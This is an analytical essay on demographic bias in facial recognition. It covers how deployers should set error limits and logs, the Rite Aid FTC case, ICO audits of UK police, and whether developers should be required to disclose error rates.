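Suppliers that withhold their results as confidential are harder to judge. A supplier with good results for every group has a commercial reason to publish them, as Paravision does, so withholding them is some evidence, though not proof, that the results are worse. The supplier may instead fear that rivals will learn about its training data, as NEC did in the *Bridges* case, or that customers will misread figures from another setting. The deployer can address both concerns by reading the report under a confidentiality agreement, or by letting an independent laboratory test the software without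 seeing its code. If the supplier turns down both offers, the deployer should refuse the product and record the date, the request and the reply. To justify the refusal, it needs to show only that it had no grounds for believing the software was unbiased.

An accuracy figure that nobody can trace should also count as missing. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited, or Corsight's claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm available. Essex's later equality assessment, however, cites a 2022 NIST result for Corsight. A buyer can settle this kind of conflict before signing by asking for the test's name, version and date and looking it up.

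### Limits to fix before seeing the results

The deployer should set a maximum rate of wrongful flags for every group and a maximum total. Without the group limits, a group that rarely visits could be wrongly flagged at a very high rate while the total stayed low. The total needs its own limit because even a low rate can produce many mistakes in a busy place. A workable way to handle uncertainty is to deploy only if the top of the 95% range for each group's rate is below the maximum. If a group's estimate is below the maximum but the top of its range is above it, the deployer restricts the system while collecting more evidence. If the estimate itself is above the maximum, the deployer pauses the system and changes the threshold or the software.

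The software should enforce a minimum image quality, because staff under pressure will search with whatever they have. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the police inspectorate's November report, users of retrospective search have uploaded pictures that were blurred or contained several faces.

The list of excluded uses should include every use the developer excludes and any the deployer has not tested. For the detective unit, that could mean excluding searches that use images of masked suspects, artists' sketches or photographs of lookalikes.

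If a system hasn't been tested in low light, the deployer can switch it off after dark. An untested demographic group is harder to exclude, because the camera scans everyone who walks in. To ignore alerts for Asian customers, for example, a guard would have to guess people's ethnicity. Until the deployer has results for that group, it should assume an error rate at least as high as the worst it has measured, and limit what staff may do to anyone the system flags.

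### The shop's decision

All the figures in this example are invented. At a threshold of 62, System S produced more false alerts for Black women than the shop's limit of two per 10,000 visits, and nobody had tested it on Asian customers. The shop paused deployment and asked for a new test.

The developer paid for the test because it can spread the cost over many customers. A laboratory repeated the earlier test at a stricter threshold of 66, with 400 people from each of six groups. About 7,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly visits, or 364,000 a year, happen in good light.

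| Group | Visits a year in good light | False alerts per 10,000 visits (95% range) | Expected false alerts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40,000 | 1.0 (0.4–2.5) | 4.0 |
| Black men | 33,000 | 0.25 (0.0–1.4) | 0.8 |
| Asian women | 29,000 | 0.75 (0.3–2.2) | 2.2 |
| Asian men | 25,000 | 0.25 (0.0–1.4) | 0.6 |
| White women | 131,000 | 0.25 (0.0–1.4) | 3.3 |
| White men | 106,000 | 0 (0.0–1.0) | 0 |

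The shop should expect about 11 false alerts a year. Black women make 11% of the visits and would receive 37% of the false alerts. Every estimate is below the ceiling, but the ranges for Black women and Asian women extend above it. If the laboratory tested 800 Black women and their rate stayed at 1.0, the top of their range would fall to just under 2.0.

The stricter threshold also reduces the share of listed people the software recognises in good light, from 87% to 80%. The shop checked this by sending 60 volunteers through its own entrance. The system recognised 46 of them, or 77% (range 65% to 86%), so the laboratory's figure of 80% looks believable here. People on the watchlist make about two visits a week, including 73 a year in good light, and the system would recognise them on 58 of those. There would also be 11 false alerts, so about one alert in six would be wrong.

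Given these numbers, the shop restricts the system. It runs only in good light, with only adults on the watchlist. After an alert, two employees compare the faces separately. If both see a match, an employee may greet the customer and stay nearby. Nobody may search a customer, accuse them or ask them to leave because of an alert. The restriction on staff stays in place until larger tests bring both ranges for women under the ceiling.

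A sceptical director might still refuse to deploy the system. If each true alert prevented the theft of £50 of goods, the system would save at most £2,900 a year, which might not cover its price. Better-placed shelves or another employee at the door could prevent as much theft without scanning 364,000 faces. The case for deployment is stronger if the watchlist contains people who have attacked staff. The first question in the procedure is therefore about the system's purpose and the alternatives, and error rates are considered only afterwards.

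### Where a second attempt is cheap

A phone's owner can try again or enter a passcode, and a traveller at an airport gate can look at the camera again or go to a staffed desk. If a gate fails on 3% of honest attempts, and the attempts are independent, about one traveller in 37,000 fails three times in a row.

Repeated attempts at an airport face recognition gate are rarely independent. A detector that misses someone because of a bright window behind them will probably miss them again, so any limit on the gate's failure rate should count the people who fail every attempt. Suppose 5,000 travellers use the gates each day and a tenth of them have very dark skin. If 8% of that tenth fail every attempt, against 0.5% of everyone else, about 62 people a day go to the staffed desk and lose a few minutes each, and 40 of them have very dark skin. The airport can reasonably deploy the gates with a well-staffed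 desk, but it should also replace the detector, because the same people will queue on every trip.

Allowing retries also helps impostors. At a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger who gets three attempts has about a three in a million chance of being accepted, so a phone or gate must limit the number of tries and use a threshold set for the worst-affected group.

The shop's customers can't make a second attempt, because they don't know that software has compared their faces with a watchlist. The first sign of a mistake may be an employee walking towards them.

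### Rite Aid

According to a complaint the FTC filed in December 2023, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or causing trouble. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with them and that the system had been a pilot in a limited number of shops.

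According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not ask its suppliers how accurate the software was or test it before use, even though one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The company also did not consider that mistakes might affect some groups more than others. About 80% of its shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops that used the system were in areas where they were not.

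Rite Aid's watchlist held tens of thousands of people, and many of the pictures were poor ones from security cameras, employees' phones or news reports. The company encouraged security staff to add as many people as possible and kept the pictures indefinitely. Over five days, a single picture triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle.

Rite Aid staff acted on such alerts by following customers, searching them, ordering them out or calling the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother said she had to miss work because the child was so distressed. In another case they called the police about a Black woman, although the person on the watchlist was a White woman with blonde hair. Comparing the two pictures should have revealed the error, but the FTC said that Rite Aid had not properly trained staff to expect false matches.

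Rite Aid did not tell customers about its facial recognition system and discouraged employees from mentioning it, which removed one of the few ways the company might have learned of its mistakes. It also did not track the system's false positive rate. Staff could eventually report a bad match, but the company did not make sure they did. The FTC found that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid stopped using the software in July 2020, the month Reuters revealed the programme.

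The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. The company paid no fine. After the ban, it would have had to tell people when it put them on a watchlist or acted on a match, and to shut down any system whose risks it could not control, but it closed its last shops in October 2025.

Asking almost any of the seven questions would have stopped or shrunk this programme. Someone with no expertise could have detected the 900 alerts by counting the alerts for each picture and noticing that the same person was reported in New York and Seattle on the same day.

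### Logs, retests and reasons to pause

The log should record every alert, with its time, camera, score, software version, watchlist picture, each reviewer's decision, what staff did and whether the match proved correct. Greater Manchester Police's *LFR Register of Deployments* (2026) is a useful public example. In three deployments in July 2026, the force scanned 49,484 faces against watchlists of just under 10,000 people and recorded 32 alerts, eight arrests and no false alerts.

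The register has no column for the sex or ethnicity of the people flagged. There were no false alerts among 49,484 faces, so the true false alert rate for the whole crowd is probably below one in 16,500. But for a group that made up 5% of the crowd, the rate could still be about one in 800.

The shop has a similar problem, because it expects only one false alert a quarter for Black women. If it pauses whenever there are three or more in a quarter, chance alone will cause a pause in about 8% of quarters. If the true rate tripled, it would pause in only 58% of quarters. A chain or supplier that pooled the logs of 200 such shops would expect 200 false alerts a quarter and would easily notice a rise to 600. Suppliers are therefore better placed than any one shop to monitor error rates by group, and contracts should require them to do so and share the results.

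Since counts accumulate slowly, the shop also needs triggers that do not depend on them. It should pause the system if:

- staff search, bar or report a customer to the police after a wrong match;
- one watchlist picture produces a run of false alerts, or alerts in distant shops on the same day;
- the software version or threshold changes without a new test;
- more than 5% of faces in a monthly sample are below the minimum size.

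Any manager on duty should be able to switch the system off, but only the director who approved its use should be able to restart it, after reading a written explanation of the fault and the repair.

The contract should give the shop notice of any software update and let it keep the tested version until it has run its saved footage through the new one. Comparing the two versions' results face by face reveals changes even when the average stays the same, such as fewer false alerts for men and more for women.

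The shop should tell a wrongly flagged customer straight away that software made a false match, and explain how to complain and get the record corrected. It should also tell the supplier, because other shops may have the same fault. The ICO waited a long time to hear of the bias in the Police National Database, which shows that notice to the regulator needs its own deadline. UK law gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious breach of data security, but finding that an algorithm is biased doesn't normally count as one. A deployer could adopt the same limit for any error pattern that exceeds its ceiling. From December 2027 the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. They will also have to suspend a system and inform the supplier and regulator if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

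### What the ICO found in police forces

The ICO has been checking whether police do this kind of work. It began with a joint audit of two Welsh forces, described in its *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report*. It then published audits of Essex and Leicestershire in March 2026 and of West Yorkshire Police (2026) in June. It also scheduled an audit of Greater Manchester for April, according to its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). The forces consented to the audits.

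In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO concluded from the audits up to March that all forces should routinely test for bias and discriminatory outcomes, whether these arise from the technology's design, its training data or the make-up of the watchlist. It said that without such tests there was "a real risk of unfairness". It also wanted forces to train staff better and keep their policies up to date.

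The ICO's overall report followed on 18 August. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* lists checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias as one of five areas that needed improvement. The ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The recommendations covered good practice as well as legal compliance, so the total is not a count of breaches. The ICO audited how forces govern their systems, and its findings do not establish how often the software is wrong for any group. The need for good governance may be growing, since Infosecurity Magazine quotes the ICO's deputy commissioner as saying that more forces are adopting live facial recognition with no experience of using it in public.

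Essex Police had already paused its live facial recognition deployments when the auditors arrived in November 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the audit found that the force had escalated the accuracy and bias risks to a working group and a strategic board. The ICO told the force to reduce those risks before resuming. A pause should work roughly this way, with senior people responsible for the fault and a condition for restarting.

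Essex has been less thorough about its watchlists. In *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026), published in May, the force defends not routinely recording the demographics of people on them by saying that it selects people using crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. But a list compiled without regard to ethnicity can still be unbalanced, because crime data partly reflect whom the police have stopped and arrested before. In March, the ICO had named the make-up of watchlists as a possible source of bias that forces should test for, and Essex cannot do that routinely without demographic records.

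## Whether disclosure before deployment should be compulsory

A shop that refuses any product without published error rates protects its own customers, but the shop next door can still buy that product. Only a legal duty would bind every developer. The case for one rests on four claims:

- developers know where their software fails, or can find out cheaply;
- deployers and the public cannot easily find out for themselves;
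- the errors fall on people who did not choose the system;
- developers have not disclosed enough voluntarily.

It also assumes that disclosure changes what developers sell or what deployers do.

### What developers know, and the cost of finding out

A developer that submits its software to NIST gets false match rates for 50 groups without recruiting volunteers. IntelliVision had NIST results while it was advertising "zero bias". For good portraits, the first claim is therefore true of any developer that takes part.

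Accuracy results for poor images cost more to produce. The Federation of American Scientists warns that bias is harder to measure in uncontrolled settings. In *Home Office Consultation*, the UK's biometrics commissioner, Webster, adds that robust evaluations can be slow and expensive, so there is a risk that suppliers' own assessments will replace independent ones.

Even an expensive test costs less in total if the developer runs it once than if each customer runs it. Suppose a staged test needs 2,400 volunteers at £100 each, which comes to £240,000. A developer with 200 shops as customers could recover that by charging each one £1,200. If every shop ran the test itself, they would spend £48 million in total.

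The objection that a duty would hurt small suppliers is still serious. The same £240,000 is 12% of sales for a developer that sells £2 million a year and 0.1% for one that sells £200 million. But the objection applies mainly to compulsory testing, because compulsory disclosure costs almost nothing if a supplier may write "not tested". A rule that allowed this would reward developers for not testing, so it would need to require some cheap minimum test, such as a NIST test of the version on sale. Webster suggests a standard national process for evaluations or, if the regulator lacks the money to run them, licences for independent testers.

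### What deployers and the public can find out

Trade bodies such as the Security Industry Association respond to critics by citing NIST's public results, which buyers can read for free. But these results cover only the algorithms that developers chose to submit, which may not be the versions they sell, and they reflect thresholds that a buyer may not use.

Large deployers can test the systems themselves, as the Home Office did for the Police National Database, but it withheld the findings. A disclosure duty on developers would not have made those findings public, because the deployer's side held them. JUSTICE, a UK law reform charity, wants the law to require publication of evaluations, demographic performance and deployment records, and to give researchers access.

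The public knows the least about how facial recognition is used. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) points out that people cannot protest or seek redress over a decision if they do not know that facial recognition informed it. *Facial Recognition Technology* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2024) found no comprehensive data on how often American police use the technology or how many wrongful arrests have followed. Disclosing error rates in a buyer's manual would not help with either problem.

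### Who pays for an error

A shop loses money when the software misses a thief, so it has a reason to ask about misses. A false match harms the innocent customer more than the shop. Developers competing for shops' business therefore have a stronger incentive to reduce misses than false matches. This is consistent with Paravision's list of leading algorithms, whose false match rates for the demographic group each handles worst differ far more than their miss rates.

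The claim that people did not choose the system is much weaker for phones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an estimated 131 million Americans use facial recognition every day, for example to unlock a phone or a banking app. Most of them chose to, and a false match would expose their own data. A tenant whose landlord installs a facial recognition lock did not choose it, although the lock, like a phone, checks a face against one claimed identity. A disclosure law should therefore depend on whether people can decline the system, rather than on whether it compares a face with one other or with many, which is the distinction the EU uses.

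### Whether voluntary disclosure has failed

Voluntary disclosure is patchy, though that doesn't quite mean it has failed. Paravision publishes its worst-group rate, Amazon gives one without naming the group, and Microsoft's documents contain none.

Market pressure can make developers disclose accuracy figures only if buyers care when those figures are missing. An opponent of regulation could argue that if buyers treated silence as a bad sign, the developer with the best results would publish first, then the next best, until only the worst had a reason to stay silent. But a shop that loses nothing from false matches has little reason to care whether the figures are published.

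Regulators and researchers doubt that developers will fill gaps in disclosure voluntarily. Webster says that voluntary standards cannot be relied on to safeguard human rights, and Learned-Miller and colleagues say that business priorities will not always match the public's. The industry does not oppose regulation as such. In the Home Office's November announcement, the trade body techUK said its members support "clear, consistent regulation". In 2020 Microsoft said it would not let police use its facial recognition until the United States had a federal law on the subject, but neither its statement nor techUK's commits anyone to publishing error rates by group.

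### What happened after researchers named companies

The best evidence that disclosure changes products comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to *Gender Shades*. The *Gender Shades* results went privately to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017 and were published with the companies' names in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' software on the same photographs of members of parliament. They also tested software from Amazon and from Kairos, a small developer, neither of which the first study had named.

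| Company | Named in the first study | Days from private notice to new version | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 66 | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 189 | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 190 | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | | Not measured | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | | Not measured | 22.5 points |

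The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making the software worse for everyone else. The researchers had not shared the test photographs with any company, but the first study gave enough detail for others to rebuild the set. The new versions of the software may therefore be tuned to those photographs and be less accurate on other faces.

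The study does not prove that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their software may have been improving as well, and IBM may have been working on its new version before it received the notice. The study also tested software that guesses people's sex, so it does not show whether developers would reduce false matches as quickly. Gaps persist in NIST's tables even though they name every developer, which suggests that naming developers is not enough to close them.

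A law that required companies to disclose "the error rate" without saying how to calculate it would allow them to report very different figures. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of deployers, and the known cases are mixed. UK police chiefs raised the Police National Database's threshold after they learned of the bias, then lowered it a month later. Essex Police paused and asked for better software, but went back to the same threshold. But Learned-Miller and colleagues report that grassroots campaigns stopped planned facial recognition at concerts, universities and housing complexes. It is unclear how much error rates influenced those decisions, but the campaigners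 could stop the plans only because they heard about them in time.

### Trade secrets, local conditions and figures that date

In the *Bridges* case, NEC objected that details of its training data were commercially confidential. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold code and training data but a poor reason to withhold error rates. A rival would learn from error rates how well the software works, which it may already know from NIST, but very little about how to build it.

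Microsoft's objection that results depend on each customer's cameras and settings is stronger, as Corsight's results in Chelmsford showed. A law that required only results on good images could put a figure like the 99.8% from Corsight's US trial on every product and make buyers more confident. The law should also require results on a fixed set of worse images, with small, turned and backlit faces. The deployer would still have to test the system with its own cameras.

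Accuracy figures go out of date quickly, since the order of NIST's leading algorithms changes within months. But a developer can test each new version on stored images, which takes computer time and no new volunteers. Each disclosure statement would then apply only to the version it describes. The disclosure requirement should also cover old software still on sale, or developers will have a reason not to update it.

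These objections affect what a disclosure duty should contain more than whether there should be one. The evidence justifies a modest duty to disclose error rates for combined groups such as Black women, at stated thresholds and on both good and poor images, and to identify every group and condition that was not tested.

### When the deployer knows and carries on

A deployer can read the disclosed information and still deploy the system. The Federation of American Scientists says that inappropriate use of results can matter more than technical error. In Christopher Gatlin's case, the detective searched with a picture of a hooded, masked face, and could see that it was a bad picture without a table of error rates.

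This objection is damaging because it follows from the argument for a duty to disclose. If shops neglect false matches because the people harmed are strangers, telling a shop its false match rate will not make it care. Disclosure has to reach people who do care, or who can make the deployer care, such as customers, regulators, courts and defence lawyers. That is a good reason to require publication before deployment instead of a confidential report to the buyer.

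Publishing accuracy figures helps only if somebody acts on them. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* calls the data protection regulator's enforcement mechanisms ineffective so far, and a regulator that rarely enforces the law will not do so more often just because it has better figures. A published warning is more useful in court, where a wrongly accused person could use it to show that the police or shop knew of the risk.

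### When the system is accurate

Other critics think the focus on error rates is misplaced. The National Academies distinguish the harm of surveillance from the harm of mistakes and note that some harms become more prominent as the technology improves. Cheap, accurate recognition could reveal a person's habits and associations, and might deter people from going to a protest.

Big Brother Watch argues that people should not have to identify themselves to police unless they are suspected of a crime, and that live facial recognition reverses this principle by checking everyone. In their 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned over 11,000 faces for each arrest. The trial produced nine false alerts, and removing them all would have left that ratio essentially unchanged.

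The government responds that the scanning catches dangerous people. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that the Metropolitan Police recorded 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras help police find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weak evidence that they deter anyone, because the Home Office gives no figure for a similar area without cameras.

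The regulators take positions in between. The ICO supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent, with effective safeguards. Webster says the technology conflicts directly with fundamental rights but can contribute significantly to policing. He would reserve intrusive uses for very serious offences.

Error rates matter even though, as critics rightly say, they cannot settle how much surveillance a society should accept. Big Brother Watch's minimum demand is for the UK to match the EU, whose law still allows some live scanning, and the people scanned under those exceptions would need protection from false matches. But a disclosure law that covered only accuracy could help to justify more scanning if the figures were good. Publishing the number of people scanned, the locations and the make-up of the watchlists would give the public a basis for judging the surveillance.

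### Testing, standards, licences and bans

The next table gives judgements about what disclosure and each of its main alternatives could have changed in three cases from earlier sections and in the case of a system that makes no mistakes.

| Measure | Bias in the Police National Database | Gatlin's arrest | Rite Aid's false alerts | Accurate scanning of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses error rates | The Home Office could have seen the gap before its 2021 upgrade | Little, unless police obeyed the stated limits | The company could not have claimed ignorance | Nothing |
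| Deployer publishes independent tests | The public could have known in 2024 | Little | Customers could have objected | Little |
| Minimum accuracy standard | A stricter threshold or new software | Nothing, unless it covered poor images | Different software, or none | Nothing |
| Licence for each type of use | Conditions on the threshold | A ban on masked faces, if enforced | Rules for staff and watchlists | Limits on purpose |
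| Ban on live use | Nothing | Nothing | No system, if the ban covered shops | No scanning |

Independent testing before deployment has the widest official support in the UK. In its consultation papers, the Home Office expected a new oversight body to set national quality standards that would ensure such tests take place. Webster wants independent evaluations before and during use, covering weather, lighting and false positives at different thresholds, with the results clearly explained to the public before deployment. Independent testing addresses the worry that developers will overstate how well their own products perform, but it does not settle how bad a result has to be before a deployer must stop.

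A minimum accuracy standard does settle that, but one limit cannot suit every use. Suppose the law allowed a false match rate of one in a million for the worst-affected group. About one in 3,300 innocent visitors from that group would trigger an alert in a shop with 300 people on its watchlist. Nearly every search of the Police National Database for someone who is not in it would return a false match. A useful standard would therefore limit the share of people or searches wrongly flagged in each kind of use, as the shop's own ceiling did.

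A licence can set such limits for each use. Learned-Miller and colleagues propose a US federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices. Manufacturers would state an intended use, the office would sort uses by risk, and makers of the riskier systems would have to report errors and harms. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because the accuracy of facial recognition varies with local conditions such as lighting, so approval for a type of use would still have to be followed by a test at each site.

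Webster proposes a British version. An organisation would commit an offence if it conducted a regulated activity without meeting the legal conditions. Low-risk users would follow a code and face audits. Medium-risk users would also send the regulator their evidence. For high-risk uses, the regulator would make sure the technology had been properly evaluated. He would include shops, because strict rules for police alone could encourage unreliable private systems whose data the police then use. JUSTICE wants independent authorisation before the riskiest deployments, such as live use. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, wants tiers of authorisation for searches of databases that were not built for law enforcement.

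A licensing system depends on its regulator's staffing. Webster's office built up a considerable backlog of applications to keep people's biometric data because his post had stood vacant and the law lets nobody else decide them. A similar gap at a licensing body could delay good systems or, if old licences stayed valid in the meantime, leave bad ones in use.

Civil liberties groups mostly want facial recognition banned, with limited exceptions. Big Brother Watch would ban live facial recognition outright. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* proposes prohibiting facial recognition in most cases and restricting the rest to very specific circumstances, while Liberty prefers a short list of lawful purposes. In the United States, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports on a bill that would require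 Congress to explicitly authorise federal biometric systems. Replying to an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon argued instead that life would be much worse if governments outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it.

A ban does not require an agreed test or an expert regulator to measure error rates, and it is the only measure in the table that would stop mass scanning by accurate systems. But it would also give up benefits. The Federation of American Scientists cites police in New Delhi who used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children. A ban on live use alone would not have prevented the arrests of Porcha Woodruff, Christopher Gatlin and Robert Williams, which followed searches with stored images. A legislature that banned live scanning would still need a disclosure rule for the searches it continued to allow.
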